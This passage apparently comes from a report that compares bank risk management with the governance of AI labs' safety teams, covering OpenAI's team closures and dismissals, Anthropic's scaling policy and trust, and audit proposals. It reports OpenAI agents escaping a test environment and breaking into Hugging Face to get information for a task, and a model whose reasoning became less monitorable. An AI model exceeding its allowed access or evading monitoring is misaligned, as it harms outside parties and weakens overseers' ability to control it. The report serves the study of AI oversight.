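| Banks with stronger risk functions had smaller losses | Weakly | The direction is plausible for labs, but the losses studied were the banks' own |
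| Forcing banks to have a risk committee or CRO did not make them safer | Weakly | Banks already had examiners and many other rules, while labs have few |
| The size of the estimated reduction in tail risk | No | Labs have no comparable outcome |
| Banks that did badly in one crisis tended to do badly in the next | No | Labs have not been through comparable crises |
| Numerical limits show when a business is taking too much risk | Not yet for catastrophic harm | Labs can't measure that risk well enough, though they could set a minimum testing time for each model |

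## What happened to OpenAI's safety teams as the company grew

OpenAI has closed, merged or moved several of its safety teams since 2024. Meanwhile, its annualised revenue rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. Outsiders know more about these changes than about similar changes at any other AI company. But much of what they know comes from former employees or reporters' unnamed sources, and OpenAI disputes important parts of it.

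### The Superalignment team and its 20%

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team and gave themselves four years. OpenAI publicly promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over those four years.

The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it became a smaller share of the total as the company grew. By Friar's figures, OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing power in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. 20% of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. This estimate is rough because OpenAI may have contracted for more computing power in 2023 than it was using. A promise of 20% of each year's computing power would have kept pace with growth.

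Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into other research groups. Leike said he left because "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever made no such complaint, and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

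Kahn reported a few days later that the team had never come close to its 20% and that leaders had repeatedly refused its requests. His sources were unnamed people who knew the team's work. Leike's public complaint partly supports their account, but only OpenAI's records could show how much the team received.

A month before the team closed, OpenAI dismissed a team member, Leopold Aschenbrenner. By his account, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo warning that spies, especially Chinese ones, could steal the company's models and research secrets, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says he then received "an official HR warning for sharing the memo with the board". OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. If his account is right, OpenAI staff could take concerns to the board but risked punishment for doing so.

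In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the safety of very advanced AI remained at the company, according to Fortune (2024). He also said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and he said he could not speak for everyone who had left. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

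### Advisory teams close and leaders change

The next team to close was AGI Readiness, which advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He cited limits on what he could publish as one reason, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

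By February 2026 OpenAI had also closed its seven-member Mission Alignment team and reassigned the staff. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) counts this as the second alignment team OpenAI eliminated, and notes that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" with no team. The comparison with Superalignment is weak, because Mission Alignment mainly helped employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission. When Mission Alignment and AGI Readiness closed, OpenAI lost people whose job was to raise awkward questions, but neither team had the power to stop a release.

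Changes at the Preparedness team were more serious because it tested models for catastrophic risks. Its first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to other research in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been "the only person in there with a safety-focused role who was empowered", though one anonymous remark is weak evidence of how much power he had. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had given up the job by April 2025, and in December 2025 OpenAI advertised for another head. HBOS similarly had three risk directors in three years. Each new head has to build relationships again while the company keeps growing.

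In early 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The order of events is consistent with OpenAI punishing her for dissent, but also with the company's explanation.

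### A committee with power to stop a release

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after the Superalignment leaders left. Altman was one of its first members but left that September, when the committee became an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. OpenAI said the committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

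At first the company could have withdrawn this power whenever it liked. That became harder in 2025 because of OpenAI's unusual structure, in which a nonprofit controlled a business that raised money from investors. When OpenAI wanted to restructure, former employees and others warned that the plan would strip the attorneys general of California and Delaware of their power to oversee it, as Fortune reported. In October 2025 the two attorneys general, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, agreed not to oppose a revised plan, on conditions that included these:

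- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, which appoints and can remove the directors of the business.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- Its chair may not be a director of the business, but can attend that board's meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' returns.

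The last condition addresses a problem Beltratti and Stulz found in the crisis, when banks with shareholder-friendly boards did worst. It may be hard to enforce, because a director who wants an early release can usually find a reason for it in the mission. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the business when the agreement took effect. The conditions protect the committee but not the staff who supply its evidence, and they give the committee no say over who heads safety or how many staff that person has. The committee's four part-time directors can halt a dangerous model only if somebody tells them about the danger. Credit Suisse's directors, for example, had seen the name Archegos only once before the default.

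Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings were confidential. The committee may have used its power often or never. As with bank risk officers, a lack of vetoes would not prove that it was weak.

### Safety moves under research

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one leader. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under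 two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

OpenAI has a good argument for joining the two, because researchers make many of the decisions that affect safety long before anyone tests a finished model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is an example. Safety staff look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable", and safety researchers warned that technical changes in the model could make abuse harder to detect. A safety team that first saw Astra just before its release could have asked only for extra safeguards or a delay, but safety staff who worked with the designers could have argued against the changes while they were easy to undo.

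A merger could also help a safety team get computing power. Leike led a separate team to which OpenAI had publicly promised resources, but by his account it still ran short of it. An executive responsible for both research and safety can move computing power from one to the other without winning it from a rival department.

But she can also move it the other way. OpenAI's researchers build its product, so putting Glaese in charge of both research and safety is a little like asking a bank's head of lending to supervise its credit officers. American rules for large national banks forbid that arrangement. If Glaese reports to Chen, as his memo suggests, Jain now reports to Altman through two executives responsible for research. That may make it harder for safety staff to take a dispute with research to somebody neutral. Astra is a poor test of whether the merger's benefits outweigh this problem,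 because OpenAI released it less than two months after the reorganisation and must have made most of its design choices before the merger.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said that the team still existed, and that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

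Both accounts describe senior staff who each handle one area of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts disagree on whether those people still form a team. This matters if nobody else compares risks across areas, for example when a model is slightly more dangerous in three areas at once. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results from all these areas and advises the leadership, so that group may still make the comparison. Constantin reports that the company described the change as streamlining ahead of its public share sale. If so, the change fits the view that safety structures follow a firm's commercial aims, though companies also reorganise before share sales for more routine reasons.

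### Outside investigators and a delayed model

The reorganisation took place around the time of OpenAI's most serious known safety failure. On 21 July the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for information to help them with a task. OpenAI let two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records, and METR published their findings on 26 August.

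Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September that OpenAI had reportedly set the terms of this investigation and limited it to one week of data. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 messages from the agents on an abandoned German website. Blumenthal asked when the Safety and Security Committee had learned of the break-ins, and whether OpenAI or its board had ever rejected one of its recommendations. The answers would be better evidence of the committee's power than its written mandate is. Representative Greg Casar, who had sent OpenAI his own questions, called its reply insufficient and complained that the company had not released the agents' logs.

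On 12 September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. On 28 September, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

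The delay is the best public evidence that safety staff at OpenAI could still hold back a product after the merger. OpenAI credited its researchers, and neither its announcement nor Jain's statement, as Beaumont reports them, mentions the committee. The committee's members may have been involved in private, but the episode does not show them using their power. It is also hard to tell how much the researchers' own authority mattered, because the company announced the delay one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when lawmakers were already angry about the break-ins. Without that political pressure, the same objection might have carried less weight.

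### Three dismissals in October

Days later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

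OpenAI says the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not say what the violations were. It also shared an internal memo with NPR in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

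The researchers gave their side in posts on X and in a letter of 8 October to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Each describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details and only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that he tried to follow policies which the company was still writing during the investigation.
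- Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denies it. He was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang says the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

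All three deny giving The Information the material for an article about Astra's design. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

METR's role in the dismissals is unclear. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But it told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, in NPR's paraphrase, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to restrict outside evaluators, while OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR published a critical review of OpenAI's internal monitoring later in October, but it covered the system as of July, so it provides little evidence about access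 after the dismissals.

Both accounts could be largely true. Records of a break-in can contain details that would help another attacker, and a company has good reason to control who sees the design of its newest model. An employee could break a sensible rule while doing safety work that the company had asked for. But a rule that is still being written is hard to follow, and OpenAI could have warned Korbak or given him a different job. Without seeing the rule, the messages and the findings of OpenAI's investigation, outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissal was proportionate.

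Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals could make other staff more cautious. An employee who works with METR and doesn't know which of Korbak's messages caused the trouble may send fewer. The letter asks OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside groups, which would help even if the company was right to dismiss all three.

The researchers wrote to the committee after they lost their jobs, and neither side describes a hearing before the committee. Most bank rules would not have protected them either, because rules on board approval usually cover the chief risk officer and not the staff. Whistleblower laws would help only if OpenAI had punished them for a protected report.

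### What the changes did to the safety teams' power

The table compares the main changes with the five signs of power set out at the start: the right to stop a decision, access to information, access to the board, control of budget and staff, and protection from dismissal.

| Change | Effect on power | View it fits best | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment closes, 2024 | Less control of budget and staff | The firm's appetite for risk | How much computing power the team received |
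| AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment close, 2024 and 2026 | Fewer staff to inform leaders, no veto lost | The firm's appetite for risk | Whether leaders had used the teams' advice |
| Attorneys general set conditions, 2025 | Stronger right to stop a release, and a committee chair who can attend the business's board | Outside compulsion | Whether the committee has ever stopped or changed a release |
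| Safety joins research, July 2026 | Earlier information, less independent route to the top | Daily work inside the business | Whether Glaese has backed safety staff against a research deadline |
| Preparedness divides its work by subject, July 2026 | Possibly a weaker overall view of risk | Formal rank, if no senior person now speaks for the whole | Who compares risks across subjects |
| GPT-6.1 Astra delayed, September 2026 | Right to delay used in practice | Daily work or outside compulsion | Who made the decision, and what it cost |
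| Three researchers dismissed, October 2026 | Little visible protection from dismissal | The firm's appetite for risk, if the researchers are right | What they did, and which rules they broke |

The idea that safety structures follow a firm's appetite for risk fits several rows, but it can explain opposite outcomes. It explains OpenAI closing a team by saying that leaders wanted more risk, and delaying a model by saying that they wanted less. To test the idea, outsiders would need independent evidence of what the leaders wanted, such as board papers written before each change. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is at least slight evidence against the simple view that growth steadily reduces caution.

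Korbak and Balesni had influence through their daily work, but it did not keep them in their jobs. According to the letter, Korbak helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and find out why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, while Balesni discussed his work with directors and top executives. Wang lost her job too, although 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that took up her idea of "pacing", or slowing development so that safety can catch up. Because this kind of influence belongs to particular people, the company can end it quickly by removing them.

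OpenAI's history supports outside compulsion more strongly than the studies of bank risk committees do. The company chose on its own to announce the 20% promise, which by Kahn's account it never kept, and to place safety under research. But it cannot lawfully abandon the October 2025 conditions just because a delay has become expensive. Those conditions are barely a year old, and they still leave OpenAI free to decide how many safety researchers it employs, whom they report to and when to dismiss them.

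## Which lab designs resemble those of well-run banks

The bank studies support having a senior risk chief with access to directors who meet often and understand the business. The failed banks suggest that executives should also not be able to push this person aside unopposed. OpenAI and Anthropic each have part of this design. OpenAI has a committee that can halt a release, but its head of safety apparently works under research executives. At Anthropic a designated officer approves releases, but the company's safety policy does not protect that officer from dismissal. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have said less about who could stop a model.

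### Who decides at Anthropic

Under its current Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what Anthropic may develop or release. Afterwards they send their decision and the colleagues' comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors.

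The directors therefore usually learn of a decision after Amodei and the officer have made it. They can still object, as a bank's risk committee can object to a loan its lenders have already signed, but reversing a decision is harder than refusing to approve it.

The one exception is that both the board and the trust must approve the report if a comparison with rival models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. For example, Anthropic might conclude that a new model could help attackers, but that rival models already on sale would help them almost as much. Such reasoning can let risk limits rise without anyone deciding to raise them. But Amodei and the officer approve the report, so they could avoid the vote by arguing that the model's risk is low in itself.

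The policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. If a release needs approval from both, the officer has a veto. But nothing in the policy's governance section stops the chief executive from replacing an officer who uses it.

Much also depends on who the officer is. GovAI notes that Anthropic has had the post since its first policy in 2023. According to AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took it on around the time of the October 2024 revision. The current policy describes the officer only as a designated member of staff, so it does not show whether he still has the job.

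A co-founder would be hard to dismiss or leave out of meetings. But he would lead research as well as have authority over safety, as Mia Glaese does at OpenAI, and he would have a lot of money at stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so a $1 rise in the share price makes each of them about $240 million richer. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the remaining fifth of that gain is still about $48 million.

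Several other rules make it harder to hide a problem. At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report. The board gets quarterly updates on suspected breaches of the policy, and at least one director receives any complaint about the officer's own conduct. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but it does not review the substance of decisions, such as whether the officer should have approved a report.

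In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust direct powers to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish what they like, including criticism of how the company treated them, except for confidential details. If the trust doesn't request a review, a full one is required only when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important.

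### What the share listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes two separate sources of control. The trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Through a company they own together, the co-founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

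Neither share gives its holders any of Anthropic's profits. By Lichtenberg's figures, the co-founders' ordinary shares are roughly a tenth of the company, so they have far more votes than their ownership alone would give them. Their special share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

This structure protects Anthropic's leaders from impatient shareholders, the problem Beltratti and Stulz raised in their study of bank boards. Investors cannot vote the leadership out, whether they want faster or slower releases, so ordinary shareholders have little power to resist if the founders themselves become willing to take more risk.

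The listing also seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. When Anthropic set it up, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend its rules without the trustees' consent, and the majority required was to grow over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Fortune (June 2026) still described investors' power to end the trust as a "kill switch". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees have their own class of shares, with votes on certain limited matters. If he is right, the power to overrule the trust has passed largely from investors to people who work at Anthropic. They may care more about safety than investors do, but the trust is supposed to restrain them.

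Outsiders can now read the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with its prospectus in October. Early that month, loops (2026) had complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that it was unpublished. Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that few outside shareholders could enforce the agreement. An investor or group would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing and until the case ended. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement. If the trustees failed to act and no investor group was large enough, enforcement would be up to Anthropic and its founders.

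### Whether Anthropic's board is independent

In 2024 an Anthropic researcher wrote that the company's board, supported by the trust, was its third line of defence, giving an independent view of key safety decisions and having the final say on releasing new frontier models. A critic replied that the board consisted of two executives, one investor and one other person, and that the trust had no expertise in AI safety. Someone else answered that the trust would soon be able to appoint three of the five directors, which could reasonably count as independent.

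The criticism of the board's membership is now much weaker. By October 2026, the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. It had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and the fourth seat was empty. The other directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, elected by holders of preferred shares.

The trust's appointees lost their majority on the board when Jay Kreps resigned in May and his seat was left empty. With six directors remaining, the trust's three appointees could only tie a vote if the other three opposed them, and loops reports that the chief executive had the right to break ties. So Dario Amodei could have won a vote on delaying a model even if every director the trust had appointed opposed him. The trust had been slow to fill a seat before, taking months to appoint its first director in 2024.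 Silicon Valley Bank had a similar problem when a vacancy left its risk function without a head.

It is unclear whether the trust filled the seat before the listing, or whether the tie-breaking rule still applied afterward. Even with all seven seats filled, the trust's majority depends on one seat that, Sharma notes, needs additional approval. The trust can fill only three of the seven on its own. Daniela Amodei, an executive, also chairs the board. Because Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, Nasdaq does not require it to have a majority of independent directors, though it may have one anyway.

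The trustees' expertise remains open to the critic's objection. Of the four in office in late October, one ran a health charity, one ran a national security think tank, one had chaired the Federal Reserve, and one taught physics at Harvard. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Any gap in their expertise may matter less than it would on a bank's risk committee, because the trustees mainly choose directors. According to the prospectus, as reported by Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, they have no authority over strategy or daily management.

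Among the directors, Narasimhan has the most obviously relevant experience, because a drug company executive has seen regulators hold up a profitable product until the tests are good enough. When the trust appointed him, Anthropic said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines.

The researcher's description of the board's job has held up less well than the claim about its independence. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer now make the ordinary decisions, and they need the board's approval only in the exceptional case of comparisons with rivals. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who had seen no explicit requirement that the company defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. The board has become more independent of management, but it does not routinely decide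 on releases.

In a bank, the third line of defence is internal audit, not the board. Anthropic's yearly procedural review is closer to internal audit than seven part-time or executive directors can be.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on councils of managers more than on a single officer. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework required the appropriate corporate body to judge a model's safety case adequate before general release if the model had reached a critical capability level. The framework named three such bodies, two inside Google DeepMind and one at Google. In April 2025 the company said Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led one of them, the AGI Safety Council.

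A council can bring together specialists whom no single officer could replace, but it can also work like Credit Suisse's committee on risky clients, where members deferred to the colleagues who knew the client and no one person was accountable for the result. To tell which is happening, outsiders would need to know who sits on the councils, whether a majority can overrule the safety staff, and where disagreements are escalated.

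Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that reached the "critical" risk level, and would not release one that reached the "high" level until safeguards had brought the risk down. But Meta did not name an officer with the authority to declare that a model had reached either level, and whoever makes that judgement has most of the power because they decide whether the rules apply.

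In 2025 xAI, now part of SpaceX, said it intended to designate "risk owners" for particular dangers. This resembles a bank's first line of defense, but it does not assign a separate person to check the owners.

### A bank-style index for five companies

The table below adapts the Risk Management Index to AI companies and adds the features that mattered in the bank failures. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks. "Documented" means public evidence shows the feature, and "absent" means the known arrangements lack it. "Undisclosed" means the company's published safety rules do not show whether the feature exists. "Open" applies only to Anthropic, whose prospectus has a management chapter that may cover what its safety policy does not.

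| Company | Named officer | Executive rank | High pay | Expert board committee | Frequent meetings | Reports to the board | Right to stop a release | Protection from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Documented | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Documented | Absent |
| OpenAI | Documented | Absent | Undisclosed | Documented | Undisclosed | Absent | Documented, for the committee | Absent |
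| Google DeepMind | Absent, councils decide | Documented, for one council's head | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Documented, for the councils | Undisclosed |
| Meta | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Documented, holder not named | Undisclosed |
| xAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

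Anthropic's row shows how much judgement these entries need. The company gets credit for having an officer because its policy creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, though the policy does not name anyone to fill it. Kaplan has held the post and would count as an executive, but the policy does not require the officer to be one, and he may have handed the job on. His pay would be a poor measure of his standing, because a founder with 240 million shares could draw a tiny salary and still be one of the most powerful people in the company.

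Sharma reports that a safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board helps oversee the safety and security of its models. This does not establish that the committee's members can judge an evaluation, or that they meet more than four times a year, the average for the banks Aebi and colleagues studied. The officer's duty to approve releases counts as a right to stop them. The last entry is "absent" because the policy does not require the board's consent to remove the officer.

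OpenAI's row combines its head of safety, who is the officer listed, with its Safety and Security Committee, which has the expertise and the right to halt a release. Stokel-Walker reports that within the company, the chief executive or someone he designates has the final say on whether a model is safe enough.

If each documented feature earns one point, Anthropic has at least two points and at most seven, depending on the five open entries. OpenAI has at least three and at most five. These ranges don't show which of the two is more like a well-run bank. Google DeepMind could score from two to seven, Meta from one to eight, and xAI could have any score. A company could raise its minimum score by publishing more, without changing how it works.

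Even with complete information, the total score could not be used to predict safety. Giving every feature one point assumes, for example, that frequent meetings matter as much as the right to stop a release. Five companies are too few to calculate reliable weights for the eight features, and labs have no agreed measure of harm to compare the scores with. Even among banks, the scores did not match every outcome, and Wachovia was one of the exceptions.

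The table is more useful for choosing questions to ask a company. One good question for Anthropic is who can dismiss the Responsible Scaling Officer. One for Google DeepMind is what happens when a safety specialist on a council is outvoted, and one for Meta is who declares that a model is too dangerous to release.

### Three lines and a chief risk officer

Schuett's proposal copies banks' three lines of defense, with research and product managers as the first, risk and compliance staff as the second, and internal auditors as the third. It would mainly prevent the kind of loss of authority seen at HBOS, where the heads of two lending divisions approved large loans for each other.

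Assigning responsibilities in this way can also reveal gaps. Suppose a lab's release team evaluates every model before customers get it, and its security team protects the weights from theft. If employees use an unreleased model to write code for three months, each team may assume that the other is monitoring it. A lab that had to name an owner and a checker for every risk would notice the gap sooner.

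The model requires extra staff, extra meetings and some duplicated work. More seriously, it may give directors false comfort, as the UBS case suggests. It is probably most useful for finding unassigned responsibilities, and a poor guide to whether the people who hold responsibilities have any power.

A chief risk officer at an AI lab would resemble the senior risk officer who raises a bank's score on Ellul and Yerramilli's index. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* proposes an officer who challenges risk decisions but does not make them. The role would help most where a company has divided safety among specialists, as OpenAI did with Preparedness, because one senior person would have to assess the combined risk and speak for safety as a whole. If the officer sat on the top executive committee, any exclusion from meetings would also be more obvious.

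Anthropic's officer is harder to ignore than one who only advises, but has more reason to defend a release afterward. A company could get some of the benefits of both roles by having the chief scientist approve releases and a separate risk officer refer disputed ones to the board.

The officer's salary would be a minor expense, but delays from disputes would be a bigger drawback, particularly for a company that releases models often. The main objection is that the few banks forced to appoint such officers became no safer. Colleagues may also take more risks once an expert is on hand, as Pernell and her co-authors suspect happened at banks. A lab that created the title without giving the officer access to the board and protection from dismissal would be copying the part of the design with the weakest evidence.

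Even a well-protected officer will struggle to stop a release if the company cannot afford the delay. Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, finance chiefs calculate the effects of a 90-day delay, including those on computing bills, promises to customers and executives' pay. This copies a bank's stress test. He also wants anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot release first and explain later.

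Anthropic could probably survive such a delay. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, so a 90-day delay that cost $5 billion would use up about 4% of it. The pressure would come more from missed forecasts, a falling share price and rivals' gains than from running out of money. Now that Anthropic is listed, missed forecasts and a falling share price would be public, so the 90-day calculation is more useful than it would have been a year ago.

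### Internal audit for AI labs

An internal audit function at an AI lab would copy the third line of defense at banks. Schuett proposed one in 2023, and in December 2025 Gomez and colleagues worked out the choices involved in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Auditors could prevent safety teams from losing authority when executives raise limits after breaches or leave safety posts empty, because they would report these actions to the directors even if the safety staff were too weak to do so.

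Gomez and colleagues distinguish three things that auditors could examine:

- the model itself, for example whether a test for dangerous abilities really measures them
- the systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and the security of its weights
- the company's decisions, including who approves releases, where disputes go and who can override a control

Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it is the most expensive, interferes most with releases and goes out of date fastest. New ways around a model's safeguards can make a good result worthless within weeks. Major releases are about 110 days apart, according to the study, so a yearly audit of one model would miss roughly two out of three.

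Auditing decisions is the cheapest of the three and delays releases least. Gomez and colleagues also expect its findings to stay valid longest, because companies seldom change their governance, but recent changes make that doubtful. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and OpenAI placed safety under a research leader twice in less than two years. A description of either company's decision rules written in January would have been out of date by August. Such changes are also a good reason to start with these audits. Bank risk officers lost authority mostly through changes in meetings, posts and limits, which an auditor can notice with little knowledge of machine learning.

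Each quarter, an auditor could check how many safety posts were vacant, how many days evaluators had for each model, which of their objections executives had overruled, and whether anybody had left after a dispute. A similar check at HBOS in 2005 would have found that three senior risk staff had left and that the new risk director came from sales.

The study favours a chief audit executive inside the company, with outside specialists for work that needs them. Employees already have access to secrets, but may hesitate to criticise people who control their careers. Outsiders are freer to criticise, but each person who can see a model's weights or security plans adds to the risk of a leak. The study's suggestions for reducing that risk include letting auditors work in a closed room and giving them access for a limited time.

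Schuett foresaw three main difficulties, which Gomez and colleagues repeat: friction with fast releases, a shortage of people with the right skills, and the problem of staying independent in a company its founders dominate. The last is the most serious. At Anthropic, an auditor's report would go to a board that an executive co-founder chairs. Audits also tend to come late. UBS's auditors took months to finish their report, and a lab might release another model in that time.

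### Safety teams as independent agencies

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) starts from a weakness in OpenAI's arrangements at the time. The board was supposed to restrain the chief executive using information from people he had chosen. The Preparedness team reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided which cases to send to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and they rotated every year. If the Preparedness team saw a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

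Caputo's remedy borrows from American agencies such as the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause. The Federal Reserve also funds itself from interest on securities it owns, so Congress cannot cut its budget each year. Caputo would have the board ratify appointments to the safety team and the advisory group, protect their members from removal, and pay for their work from money set aside in advance.

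The closest bank equivalent is the OCC's rule that directors control the hiring, removal and pay of the risk chief. Caputo would extend that protection to more of the staff. Under his plan, OpenAI would have had to show good cause to dismiss the three researchers in October 2026. The company might have shown it, since it says they broke rules on sensitive information. But somebody other than their managers could have examined the evidence before they lost their jobs.

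The plan also addresses inexperienced successors, because a board that ratifies appointments can reject a candidate for head of safety whose background is in sales. But it would not make directors favor caution, or protect cautious directors from removal. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 lost their own seats within days. Caputo takes that episode as proof that a powerful board is not enough, and he still wants outside regulation.

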